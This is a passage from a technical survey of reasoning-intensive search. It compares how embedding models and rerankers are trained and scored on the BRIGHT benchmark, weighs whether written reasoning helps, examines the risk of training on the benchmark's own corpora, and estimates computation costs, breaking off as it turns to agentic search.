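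The remaining 244,970 samples train the embedding model on long queries. BRIGHT's queries average 194 tokens, compared with about 20 in Natural Questions and MS MARCO. For these samples, the language model generated a search task, a query and a relevant passage, with target lengths of up to 2,000 words. Two of the four example tasks in its prompt resemble BRIGHT's tasks. One matches long StackExchange questions with scientific papers, and the other matches mathematics or coding questions with worked examples from textbooks.

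### What the hard queries added

ReasonIR scores 24.4 on BRIGHT's original queries. Shao and colleagues also trained versions on parts of the data. The group averages in the table are calculated from their scores on individual datasets. "Easy" means queries that the language model wrote from the same BRIGHT documents when given simple instructions.

| Training data | StackExchange | Coding | Theorems | All 12 datasets |
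|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 21.5 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| Public + hard | 20.6 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| Public + long | 24.5 | 23.4 | 19.8 | 23.2 |
| Public + long + easy | 25.5 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Public + long + hard | 24.8 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 24.4 |

Shao and colleagues' conclusion that hard queries improve retrieval and easy ones don't holds for the overall average, but almost all of the benefit is on the theorem datasets. Adding hard queries to the public and long data raised the theorem average by 4.8 points and the StackExchange average by only 0.3. The easy queries did slightly better on StackExchange, though a difference that small could be chance.

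Long queries by themselves raised the StackExchange score by 3 points. The model may have learned from them to make inferences, or it may just have become better at encoding a long post into one vector. The second explanation fits another result. ReasonIR's score keeps rising as rewritten queries get longer, while GritLM's levels off, and GritLM's training limited queries to 256 tokens.

### Pairs from solved mathematics problems

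ReasonIR's procedure does not confirm that a document helps to answer the query written from it. *RaDeR* uses mathematics problems with known answers, which provide a partial check. A language model solves each problem by building a search tree. At each point it can write one more step, write out the rest of the solution, or write a query to look up a theorem. It makes 16 passes through the tree per problem, and the search favours branches that have led to the correct answer.

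For the problem about the potter who glazes the quarters of a plate, the model might first write that two plates count as the same if one can be turned to match the other, and then search for a theorem about counting arrangements up to symmetry. If the retriever returns Burnside's lemma, the model labels it relevant, and the solution arrives at 24, the lemma becomes a relevant passage for this problem. Theorems that the model retrieved but labeled irrelevant become hard negatives. The lemma can be paired with the problem itself, with the partial solution, or with a short query written to share few words with it. The data also includes some easy queries that share many words with the theorem, to preserve ordinary matching.

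A correct answer doesn't prove that the theorem helped, since the model could have reached 24 by listing the plates. But the check is strict enough to make a small dataset useful. The best RaDeR model scored 25.5 on BRIGHT after training on 43,120 samples, 2.5% as many as ReasonIR used.

That model started from gte-Qwen2, an embedding model that already scored 23.5. Although the new training data came entirely from mathematics, the model's average on the theorem datasets fell slightly, from 25.5 to 24.6. The improvement came from coding, where the average rose from 16.3 to 21.2, and StackExchange, where it rose from 24.8 to 27.1. *RaDeR* suggests that many coding problems contain mathematical subproblems, which could explain the gain on coding but hardly the one on StackExchange.

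Another version, trained from a language model with no previous embedding training, averaged 34.3 on the theorem datasets and 24.6 overall. Training on the same pairs can therefore have quite different effects depending on what the model has already learned.

### Leaving the clue out of the passage

*DIVER* (Sun, Long and colleagues, 2025) combined about 120,000 of RaDeR's mathematical examples with medical and general ones. For some of these, GPT-4 rated pages from a web search engine from 0 to 10. The researchers used pages rated above 6 as relevant passages and pages rated below 4 as negatives, and discarded the rest.

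For harder examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the relevant passages. If a query described symptoms and asked for a treatment, the model had to work out the disease and write a page about treating it, without describing the symptoms again. The only link between the query and the passage is then the diagnosis, which the query doesn't state. R2MED tests for much the same kind of link.

The hard negatives seem less useful. For a query about growing roses, the instructions suggest passages on rose-coloured lipstick or the Wars of the Roses. These share a word with the query but not its topic, so a model could reject them by topic alone. A page on arranging cut roses in a vase would be closer to the hard negatives in BRIGHT.

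The first version of the Diver retriever scored 28.9 on BRIGHT, and a later one scored 31.9. It is hard to tell how much the new training added, because published scores for Diver's base model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, differ widely. Sun and colleagues report 5.6, *Reasoning Quality Matters* reports 16.3, and Chen, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonEmbed*, report 21.8. The first version's gain could be from 7 to 23 points. The lower end is more plausible, because the 23-point figure relies on the score of 5.6, which is less than half of BM25's.

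Diver's complete search system scores 46.8. People sometimes mistake this for the retriever's score, but the system also rewrites the query, adds BM25's scores and applies two rerankers.

### Looking past the source document

Chen and colleagues identified a weakness in training on generated queries paired with their source documents. Even with careful instructions, a query tends to reuse the document's terms or follow its content closely, and the model can learn to match on that overlap. For ReasonEmbed, they used each document only to generate a query, then looked for other passages that would help answer it.

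Chen and colleagues generated 95,960 queries from BRIGHT's 12 corpora, varying their length and the level of education needed to understand them. For each query, an existing embedding model retrieved 100 candidate passages, excluding the document the query came from. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained for this task on the output of a much larger model, then analysed what the query needed, compared this with each passage, and rated the passage's relevance from 1 to 5. They discarded queries for which it found no relevant passage, which left 81,659 queries with an average of 12 relevant passages and 86 hard negatives each.

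For the stranded sailor, a relevant passage might now come from a page on salt works, where people let the sun evaporate seawater in shallow ponds and collect the salt. The passage shares less wording with the query than the source document does, but it answers the question with the same physical fact.

An experiment that varied the relevant passages shows how much the choice of passage matters. All the models started from a version of Qwen3 that had been trained only on MS MARCO and scored 18.7.

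| Relevant passage in training | BRIGHT score |
|---|---|
| Source document | 14.5 |
| Source document, if the annotating model judged it relevant | 22.1 |
| Other passages judged relevant | 37.1 |

Training on the source documents made the model worse than it was before training. When Chen and colleagues kept only the source documents that the annotating model judged relevant, the score rose above its pre-training level, so some of the generated queries must have matched their source documents poorly. The largest gain came from using other passages, but this also gave the model about 12 relevant passages per query instead of one, so part of the gain may come from having more examples.

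The quality of the ratings mattered too. The annotating model's ratings led to a score of 32.4 without the extra training and 35.0 without written reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also gave more weight to pairs for which reasoning makes a large difference. A language model writes out the reasoning for each training query $q$, which gives a longer query $q'$. The weight depends on the ratio of the InfoNCE losses with the two queries:

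$$\text{RI}=\min\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{q}}{\mathcal{L}_{q'}},\,5\right)$$

If reasoning lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.5 on one pair and from 0.6 to 0.5 on another, their ratios are 4 and 1.2. In a batch of only these two pairs, the weights would be 4 / 5.2 = 0.77 and 1.2 / 5.2 = 0.23, so training would concentrate on the first pair. The cap prevents a few pairs from dominating.

This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 37.1 to 38.1 and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 35.3 to 37.1. The gain depends on good reasoning. The larger model scored 38.1 with reasoning by GPT-4.1-mini, but only 36.5 with reasoning by the small Qwen3-4B, which is lower than its score without weighting. The reasoning is needed only during training, so it doesn't slow down searches.

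ReasonEmbed's lead over Diver comes mainly from the StackExchange datasets, where its 8-billion-parameter model averages 43.8 and the first version of Diver averages 30.0. On coding they are about level, at 25.0 and 25.4. ReasonEmbed scores only 12.5 on AoPS, even though 7,370 of its training queries came from that dataset's corpus. The general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 9.4. Many competition problems may be too hard for the model that judged which passages share a technique.

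### A much smaller model

The retrievers above have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. SmallReason-ColBERT has 32 million and scores 21.4 on BRIGHT, about the same as GritLM, which is more than 200 times as large. It uses late interaction, so it keeps a vector for each token and scores a passage as

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_i\max_j\; q_i^{\top}d_j$$

where $q_i$ and $d_j$ are the token vectors of query and passage. Each query token contributes its similarity to the best-matching passage token. A single detail, such as the condition that a plate can turn, can affect the score without first being averaged into a vector for the whole text.

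The model takes little compute to run but needs more storage, since a passage of 100 tokens has 100 vectors instead of one. Its score is well below ReasonEmbed's but suggests that a model doesn't need billions of parameters to match the larger embedding models of 2024.

### Training on the benchmark's own passages

Other models besides ReasonEmbed were trained on data that came partly from BRIGHT. ReasonIR's hard queries come from BRIGHT's documents. Shao and colleagues selected these documents by educational value and note that people had cited many of them in answers to forum questions. RaDeR's theorems come from ProofWiki, which is also the corpus for BRIGHT's theorem statements, and Diver reuses RaDeR's examples.

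Training a model on the collection it will later search is different from training it on the test questions. Chen and colleagues excluded every gold passage when they generated queries, and they checked for copies by comparing the wording of their queries with that of the test queries. They concluded that there was no leakage. However, comparing wording can miss paraphrases, and it doesn't address the model's exposure to the collection during training.

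Excluding the gold passages could even give the model an unintended advantage. The 7,470 training queries for Biology have about 670,000 hard negatives, or roughly 12 for every passage in that corpus. If the exclusion also applied to these negatives, training would have repeatedly pushed ordinary passages away from biology questions but never the gold passages, which could then rank higher partly for that reason. Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether this happened. Training on 11 of the corpora and testing on the twelfth would be a cleaner test.

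Two earlier results suggest that exposure to the text isn't enough to raise scores. GritLM gained nothing on average from further training on BRIGHT's StackExchange text, and ReasonIR's easy queries, written from the same documents as the hard ones, lowered its overall score. But neither experiment trained a model to recognize which passages in the corpus help with which kinds of question, as training on ReasonEmbed's 81,659 queries does.

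ReasonEmbed's 38.1 therefore measures how well an embedding model can do after adapting to a known collection. The task is realistic, because a company could generate training queries from its own manuals in the same way, but the score isn't comparable with that of a model that has never encountered the collection.

R2MED is a better test of performance on new material. ReasonEmbed averages 43.2 there, compared with 34.2 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But one of R2MED's eight datasets is BRIGHT's Biology dataset, so the table leaves it out. The averages for the two other StackExchange datasets and the five clinical ones are calculated from Chen and colleagues' results.

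| Model | BRIGHT | R2MED, StackExchange | R2MED, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MS MARCO | 18.7 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 22.8 | 48.4 | 31.1 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 23.5 | 47.7 | 26.4 |
| ReasonIR | 24.4 | 42.1 | 22.7 |
| RaDeR | 25.5 | 52.0 | 28.4 |
| Diver, first version | 28.9 | 51.2 | 23.2 |
| ReasonEmbed, 8B | 38.1 | 67.0 | 31.5 |

Chen and colleagues take the R2MED results as evidence that ReasonEmbed generalises well beyond the domains it trained on. This seems right for the questions from two StackExchange sites. ReasonEmbed had trained on neither site, and it leads Qwen3-Embedding-8B by almost 19 points on these questions. On the clinical datasets, which involve exam questions and patient records, the two models are level.

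ReasonEmbed's training raised its score on the clinical datasets from 19.7 to 31.5, so the training carries over to medicine. But another model based on Qwen3 had already done just as well with broad training on ordinary search data. Beyond what that broad training provides, ReasonEmbed seems to add mainly skill at matching forum posts with reference pages.

The other specialised models have a mixed record. RaDeR improves on gte-Qwen2 in both columns. ReasonIR scores below gte-Qwen2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in both, although it scores higher on BRIGHT. Diver scores 23.2 on the clinical datasets, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the model it started from, averages 29.0. The drop is surprising because about 60,000 of Diver's training examples are medical.

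Shao and colleagues also tested whether ReasonIR helps language models answer questions from unrelated exams. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, passages retrieved by ReasonIR raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.1% to 75.0%, while passages from GritLM raised it to 74.1%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, ReasonIR raised the accuracy of another small model from 31.3% to 38.4%. Contriever, which does very poorly on BRIGHT, raised it to 36.4%. A high BRIGHT score may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a retriever will be on these questions.

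### Writing out reasoning before producing a vector

Some embedding models generate reasoning about a query and then take the query vector from the end of it. They resemble a rewriter joined to a retriever, but one model does both jobs. The simplest version needs no training. In *RITE*, introduced in *Exploring Reasoning-Infused Text Embedding with Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval* (2025), a language model writes reasoning about the query and is then told to represent the query in one word. Its internal state at that point becomes the vector. *Large Reasoning Embedding Models* (2025) instead trains a model to reason and embed as one process.

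More text doesn't always give a better vector. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, measured how the vector changes after each sentence of reasoning. Their score for the vector $z_t$ after sentence $t$ is its similarity to a relevant passage minus its average similarity to the $k$ most similar irrelevant ones:

$$S(z_t)=\text{sim}(z_t,d^+)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{sim}(z_t,d_i^-)$$

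Suppose the first sentence of reasoning for the seawater query says that seawater contains salt. The vector's similarity to the gold passage is 0.62 and its average similarity to the distractors is 0.55, so $S$ is 0.07. The next sentence says that salt doesn't evaporate, which raises the similarities to 0.70 and 0.58 and $S$ to 0.12. A third sentence, about the general importance of clean drinking water, raises the similarities to 0.71 and 0.65, but $S$ falls to 0.06. The vector after the second sentence is the best one because it has the highest $S$, even though the vector after the third is slightly closer to the gold passage.

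On BRIGHT, Luo and colleagues found that more than half of the queries had passed their best point by the tenth step. Their model, AURA, therefore learns when to stop. Training gives more weight to sentences that raise $S$. Computing $S$ requires labels, which aren't available at search time, so a small additional network predicts how good each vector is. AURA stops when the prediction hasn't improved for a set number of steps and uses the vector with the highest prediction.

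The 4-billion-parameter AURA scores 34.7 on BRIGHT with an average of 2.8 steps and 96 generated tokens per query. Stopping early cuts the time per query from 4.6 seconds to 0.76. The training queries are the hard queries from ReasonIR, which Shao and colleagues generated from BRIGHT's documents, although Luo and colleagues describe the queries as based on MS MARCO.

Without this training, the underlying language model's reasoning does not help search. When the model rewrote BRIGHT's queries for other retrievers, BM25's score fell from 14.5 to 12.9 and the score of OpenAI's embedding model fell from 17.9 to 15.2. AURA's training included reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so AURA's gain may come partly from better reasoning and partly from learning which passages are relevant.

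*Reasoning Quality Matters* describes two ways training can spoil the generated text. A model trained only to produce vectors can lose the ability to write, and may return nothing or repeat itself. It can also write fluently about the wrong thing, such as confusing coral reefs with the Coral Reef Casino. The paper's model, CoFree, first relearns to write reasoning while keeping its vectors close to the original ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that widens the gap between the scores of a relevant and an irrelevant passage, so text that raises both scores equally gets no reward.

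CoFree's 4-billion-parameter version improved on Qwen3-Embedding-4B by an average of 2.8 points over 22 datasets, 10 from MTEB and 12 from BRIGHT. Even with no change on MTEB, the BRIGHT average would have risen by only about 5 points, from 16.3 to 21.4. CoFree trained mostly on ordinary search data. Reasoning text evidently doesn't make up for a lack of training pairs that need inference.

Other models do the extra computation at search time without generating text. LaSER uses written reasoning during training to guide a series of internal states, and *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* adds "silent" tokens to the query in four stages and takes the vector from the last one. Because the intermediate steps are not text, nobody can read them to see where the reasoning went wrong.

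### Whether the text itself helps

Testing whether written reasoning improves a vector requires two models with the same starting point and training pairs, only one of which writes text. Most published comparisons change more than that, but the one in *GEM* comes fairly close. GEM, a generative embedding model, scores 29.1 on BRIGHT, while a version with the same 4-billion-parameter base, trained only to produce embeddings, scores 21.4. The training data may account for part of this difference.

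Comparisons between the best models are less favourable to written reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter ReasonEmbed generates no text at search time and scores 37.1, above AURA's 34.7 and equal to CRE-T1, which generates reasoning text before embedding. The three models are about the same size. This shows that a single pass can match these scores, but it doesn't prove that reasoning text is useless, because ReasonEmbed had the advantage of training queries from all 12 corpora.

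*The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval* (2026) tested the question more directly by removing the reasoning text from models trained to produce it, and found that this lowers performance only slightly. The benefit in those models must therefore come mainly from training. The result may not hold for BRIGHT, because the tests used image and video tasks. Matching a picture of a dog on a beach with its caption may need little inference, whereas a query about a potter's plates needs a theorem that it doesn't name.

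There is also some evidence that written reasoning still helps a well-trained embedding model. In the comparison of rewriters, ThinkQE's drafts raised a ReasonEmbed model's score from 36.2 to 39.3. A separate model with 14 billion parameters generated the drafts and had access to some search results, so the 3-point gain may come more from added knowledge than from added reasoning steps. I think it most likely that good training pairs provide most of the benefit and that written reasoning helps mainly when it adds information the embedding model lacks.

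### What the specialised models cost

Training a model for difficult queries may make it worse at easy ones. *RaDeR* reports MS MARCO results as mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. On a scale of 100, RaDeR scored 34.4, compared with 18.4 for BM25 and 41.2 for RepLLaMA, an embedding model trained on MS MARCO. The paper concludes that training for reasoning doesn't compromise ordinary search. But the comparison omits the model RaDeR was trained from, so it doesn't show whether the training caused a loss.

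Luo and colleagues found that AURA did about as well on MS MARCO as another retriever trained for reasoning, which has the same limitation. Shao and colleagues mixed ordinary data into the training of ReasonIR, which is a sensible precaution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ReasonEmbed would be more widely useful if its training had also included general search data.

Changing the embedding model also means encoding the whole corpus again, which query rewriting avoids. Shao and colleagues estimate the computation per token as twice the number of parameters. By that measure, encoding BRIGHT's 1,145,164 passages with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 250 times as much computation as with SmallReason-ColBERT. CoFree takes even more computation because it writes reasoning for passages as well as queries, so it must generate over a million texts before the first search.

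The amount of computation doesn't determine how long a user waits. By the same estimate, AURA needs about 2.3 trillion operations to encode a 194-token query and write its output, fewer than the 3.1 trillion ReasonIR needs to encode the query. But AURA has to produce its 96 tokens one after another, while ReasonIR can process the whole query at once. AURA's 0.76 seconds is about 12 times the 0.06 seconds that *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* reports for a BM25 search, though the hardware differed. That delay would hardly matter to someone researching a legal question, but it could add up for a system that runs dozens of searches to answer a single question.

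## Rerankers that read the query and the passage together

Even a model that reasons before producing a query vector does so without seeing any passage. A reranker instead takes the query and a passage as one input. Attention runs between the two texts, so each word of the query can change how the model processes each word of the passage.

The query about which bag costs \$1,600 requires reading the query and the passage together. A reranker has all the numbers in one input and only has to check that \$2,000 less 20% is \$1,600.

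A reranker reads the query and the passage together, so it can't start work before the query arrives. To rank the whole LeetCode corpus for one query, a reranker that scores one passage at a time would have to run 413,932 times. So a retriever first picks candidates, often 100, and the reranker reorders only those.

### What the candidates leave out

Reranking can't recover a gold passage that the retriever missed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this the bounded recall problem in *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*. With query-side BM25 and BRIGHT's original queries, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found only 39.0% of the gold passages among the first 100 results, so a reranker given those results would never receive the other 61%.

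The effect on nDCG@10 is milder than that sounds. Suppose a query has five gold passages and two of them are among the candidates. A perfect reranker puts those two first and scores

$$\frac{1+0.631}{1+0.631+0.5+0.431+0.387}=0.55$$

or 55, although it received only 40% of the gold passages. Because early ranks earn the most credit, a perfect reranker never scores below the percentage it received, so on the candidates from query-side BM25 it would average at least 39. The best score from a fixed set of BM25 candidates in Kim and colleagues' tests was 26.5. Rerankers evidently also misplace many of the gold passages they do receive.

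One way around the limit is to fetch more candidates during reranking. Kim and colleagues trained a reranker that first writes a plan listing what the answer requires. For the flowerpot query, one step might be to find out what runoff carries out of the soil. The system then looks up passages similar to the ten best so far and keeps those that fit the most promising step. This raised nDCG@10 from 20.2 to 24.7.

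Fetching similar passages without a plan lowered the score of another reranker, REARANK, from 19.1 to 13.3, probably because passages similar to an irrelevant one are mostly irrelevant too. But *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) reports that a version without a plan finds more of the relevant passages, so the benefit seems to depend on the reranker and setup.

### A reranker that made the ranking worse

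Su and colleagues tested reranking on BRIGHT in 2024. MiniLM, a small model trained on MS MARCO's web searches, scored each pair of query and passage. It is a cross-encoder, meaning it encodes both texts together. The two language models instead received the query with all the candidate passages and ranked them. The table shows average nDCG@10.

| Reranker | Candidates | BM25 | Google's embedding model |
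|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| MiniLM | 10 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| MiniLM | 100 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 10 | 15.7 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 17.4 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 17.0 | 22.6 |

With ten candidates, MiniLM could only reorder passages that already counted towards the score. With 100, it could also move passages up from lower ranks, and it mostly moved up the wrong ones. It still did better than chance, since randomly shuffling BM25's 100 candidates would score about 3.

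Su and colleagues conclude that training on MS MARCO doesn't transfer to BRIGHT. A reranker trained on MS MARCO's pairs learns to rank passages highly if they seem to answer the query directly. For the question about how cut logs can sprout, the firewood page looks more like an answer than the page about meristem does. Adding candidates brings in more pages like the firewood one. Clutter in the corpus is probably not the main cause, because on the cleaned corpora of *BRIGHT+*, MiniLM again often lowered the scores with 100 candidates, while GPT-3.5 did not.

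But MS MARCO can't be the whole explanation. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on the same set of about 386,000 MS MARCO examples. The models reranked candidates that BM25 had found using GPT-4's written reasoning. BM25's original order scored 27.0. Reranking with the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 19.0 and the 3-billion model lowered it to 24.6, but the 7-billion model raised it to 31.0. A larger model may have learned enough in its general training to infer why the meristem page helps, even if its reranking examples never required such an inference.

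### How Rank1 judges a passage

Jedidi and colleagues took their training examples from *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first reranker trained to write out its reasoning before judging a passage. Rank1's input is an instruction to decide whether the passage is relevant, followed by the query and the passage. It generates its reasoning and then the word "true" or "false".

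In one training example, the query is whether snow leopards change color. In the passage, their base color "varies from smoky gray to yellowish tan". The reasoning covers the possibility that "varies" means one animal changes over time, concludes that it probably refers to differences between animals, and ends with "false". A model that matched words or topics would very likely have accepted this passage.

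A true-or-false verdict can't order 100 candidates, so the score comes from how strongly the model favors "true" at that point:

$$R=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$ are the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives the words "true" and "false". If $z_{\text{true}}$ is 2 higher than $z_{\text{false}}$, $R$ is 0.88, and if it is 8 higher, $R$ is 0.9997.

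To create Rank1's training data, Weller and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judge 635,264 pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO. R1 judged about 80% of the hard negatives relevant, and many probably were, since they had no official label. Weller and colleagues removed pairs on which R1 contradicted a reliable label, filtered the rest with an early version of their own model, and kept 386,336. Rank1 then learned to reproduce R1's reasoning and verdict, but was not rewarded for ordering several passages correctly.

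Rank1 scored 27.5 on BRIGHT with 7 billion parameters, 28.7 with 14 billion and 29.4 with 32 billion. It reranked candidates from BM25 searches that used GPT-4o's reasoning. Those candidates scored 26.5 before reranking, so the smallest version added only one point.

That average combines large gains and losses. The 7-billion-parameter version raised the score on theorem statements from 20.2 to 37.8 and on Pony from 17.7 to 31.2, but lowered it on Earth Science from 53.6 to 36.7. Rank1 didn't receive GPT-4o's reasoning, so on Earth Science it replaced a ranking that reflected GPT-4o's knowledge with one based on the judgement of a much smaller model.

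Weller and colleagues also found that Rank1 can be too strict. Given a query about the origins of COVID-19, it rejected every passage because none named the specific market in Wuhan. Such a mistake is at least easy to spot in Rank1's written reasoning.

### One at a time, in lists or in groups

Rank1 is a pointwise reranker, so it scores each passage without seeing the others. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) contrasts this with pairwise rerankers, which compare two passages at a time, and listwise rerankers, which read several and return an order or a set of scores. Pointwise scoring is easy to run in parallel, but the model can't determine whether a passage is the best explanation available or just an acceptable one.

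A listwise reranker can compare passages directly, but 100 passages may be too many for one input. A common solution is a sliding window. The model orders the last 20 candidates, then the window moves up ten places and the model orders the 20 now in it, including the ten best from the previous window. Covering 100 candidates takes nine windows, which must be processed one after another.

ReasonRank is a listwise reranker that writes out its reasoning before ranking the passages. Wei and colleagues report that it is trained in two stages, supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, with a reward that accounts for how passages move through successive windows. According to *Think Thrice Before Reranking* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version scores 33.2 on BRIGHT after the first stage and 35.7 after the second.

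GroupRank compromises by scoring passages in small groups, so the model can compare passages within a group and score the groups in parallel. Its reinforcement learning also rewards scores that put the passages in the right order. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 39.2, compared with 38.0 for ReasonRank at the same size.

That difference is weak evidence about groups versus lists, because the two systems rerank different candidates. GroupRank takes its candidates from Diver and ReasonRank from ReasonIR, both with queries rewritten by GPT-4. The choice of candidates matters a lot. The smaller ReasonRank scores 35.7 with ReasonIR and rewritten queries, but only 26.5 with BM25 and the original queries.

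Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared three listwise rerankers on the same candidates, using 100 per query. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b are general-purpose language models.

| Source of candidates | No reranker | Qwen3-8B | ReasonRank-32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and BGE-large | 17.7 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 31.9 |
| BM25 and SPLADE-v3 | 17.5 | 29.3 | 30.9 | 33.4 |
| Diver | 29.1 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 39.1 |
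| ReasonEmbed, 4B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

A reranker adds less when the retriever is better. Reranking with Qwen3-8B raises the score by about 12 points on candidates from BM25 and SPLADE-v3 but lowers it by more than a point on candidates from ReasonEmbed.

On LeetCode, all three rerankers made ReasonEmbed's ranking much worse, lowering its score from 37.1 to between 19.4 and 25.3. Many solved exercises could plausibly help with a given query, and a reranker has no information about which ones the site has tagged as similar. But an embedding model trained on similar material may have learned what such pairs tend to look like.

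### Whether written reasoning improves the ranking

Jedidi and colleagues tested this directly. For each size of Qwen2.5, they trained one reranker on R1's reasoning and verdicts and another on the verdicts alone. They also switched off reasoning in the model trained to do it by inserting a sentence saying that it had finished thinking.

| Parameters | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | Reasoning switched off |
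|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3 billion | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The models trained without reasoning did better at every size than those trained with it, and the largest reasoning model improved by 3 points when it stopped reasoning. Rank1-7B scored 27.5, while RankLLaMA-7B, an older reranker trained on MS MARCO without reasoning text, scored only 13.9. But a model trained on Rank1's data without the reasoning scored 31.0, so Rank1's lead over RankLLaMA probably came from a better base model and cleaner examples rather than from reasoning.

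Jedidi and colleagues attribute the harm to polarized scores. Once the reasoning has concluded that a passage is relevant, the model is almost certain to favor "true". On the DL19 web searches, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave 29.0% of passages a score above 0.9 and almost none a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The model trained without reasoning scored 11.4% of passages in that range.

Suppose the candidates for the flowerpot query include a passage on how salts harm plants and another on how salts dissolve. A model that scores them 0.85 and 0.55 gets the order right. A model that reasons first and concludes "true" for both might score them 0.9996 and 0.9998, which makes their order close to arbitrary.

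Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that the gap persists in larger models. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 24.6 on BRIGHT without reasoning, 23.0 with reasoning learned from R1 and 21.8 with reasoning learned from Gemini 3 Pro. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored half a point higher with R1's reasoning, and before any training on relevance, reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 11.1 to 15.3.

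They also tried three fixes. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning models about as accurate as the models without reasoning at classifying passages as relevant or not, but the reasoning models still ranked passages worse. Training on five grades of relevance instead of two helped both kinds of model, so the gap remained. Having a separate model read the reasoning and assign the score narrowed the gap in most tests but didn't close it.

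In another experiment, a model judged relevance both before and after its reasoning. Ranking by the first judgment scored 22.0 on BRIGHT, compared with 19.5 for the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that text is too coarse to express the small differences in relevance that a ranking needs.

This isn't convincing as a strict limit, because a model that has finished reasoning can still attend to the query and the passage, though it may have learned not to. Weller and colleagues note that the answer usually appears in R1's reasoning just before the final word, so during training the model can get that word right by copying.

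Both studies trained their rerankers on MS MARCO, where few queries need much inference. They are good evidence against teaching a pointwise reranker to reason on web searches, but weaker evidence about listwise rerankers trained on harder queries. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) offers a rough comparison for the listwise case. QRRanker, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ReasonRank's data without generating any reasoning, has a higher average score on BRIGHT than the 32-billion-parameter ReasonRank. The two models also compute scores differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text, but it shows that a reranker can reach ReasonRank's level without it.

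The results in *Think Thrice Before Reranking* are more favorable to reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model with no reranking training scored 26.4 with one line of reasoning, 29.0 with four, and 34.1 when each of the four took a different perspective. More varied reasoning therefore improved the score, but the comparison doesn't test whether reasoning is better than none, because every version uses it.

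### A thousand times the computation

Wei and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations that each method needs per query.

| System | Operations per query | BRIGHT score |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEmbed, 8B | 2.1 × 10¹² | 38.1 |
| ReasonRank, 7B | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 35.7 |
| GroupRank, 7B | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 36.7 |
| ReasonRank, 32B | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 38.0 |
| GroupRank, 32B | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 39.2 |

ReasonEmbed, the embedding model trained on queries generated from BRIGHT's corpora, matches the score of the larger ReasonRank pipeline with about a thousandth of the computation. That training may inflate ReasonEmbed's score, but the computation estimates also understate what the rerankers need, because they leave out GPT-4's rewriting and the reasoning that the rerankers generate.

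That reasoning adds a lot of computation. Shao and colleagues put Rank1-7B at 9.5 × 10¹⁴ operations for a Biology query, about twice Wei and colleagues' figure for a reranker of that size. With 100 candidates, that is roughly 730 tokens per pair of query and passage. The two texts together average only about 200 tokens, so most of the rest is presumably reasoning.

An embedding model, unlike BM25, has to encode the corpus before searching it. By Wei and colleagues' estimate per text, encoding all of BRIGHT's passages with ReasonEmbed takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, as much as some 5,000 searches with ReasonRank-7B. For a collection that changes constantly or that people rarely search, BM25 followed by a reranker could therefore take less computation overall, although on BRIGHT's original queries that combination has scored 26.5, compared with 38.1 for ReasonEmbed.

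## Repeated search by a language model

In agentic search, a language model issues a query, reads the results, identifies what is still missing and searches again until it decides to stop. A rewriter, by contrast, usually writes its text before reading anything in the corpus, and a reranker reads only what the retriever has already found.

For the question about insects and LED lamps, a first search might return pages on phototaxis. After reading them, the model could find that they explain how insects respond to light but not why the response evolved. It could then search for the difference between a behaviour's trigger and its evolutionary reason, which the missing gold passages cover. Repeated search could even help with the handbag query, which contains nothing a rewriter can use. If the retriever finds the right conversation, the model can do the arithmetic itself.

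Retrieval is then much easier. The retriever no longer has to connect a lamp with a page on causation in one step, because the model breaks the search into narrower queries that more closely resemble the pages that answer them. This could mean that any retriever will do, as long as the model is good enough.

### Splitting a question into aspects

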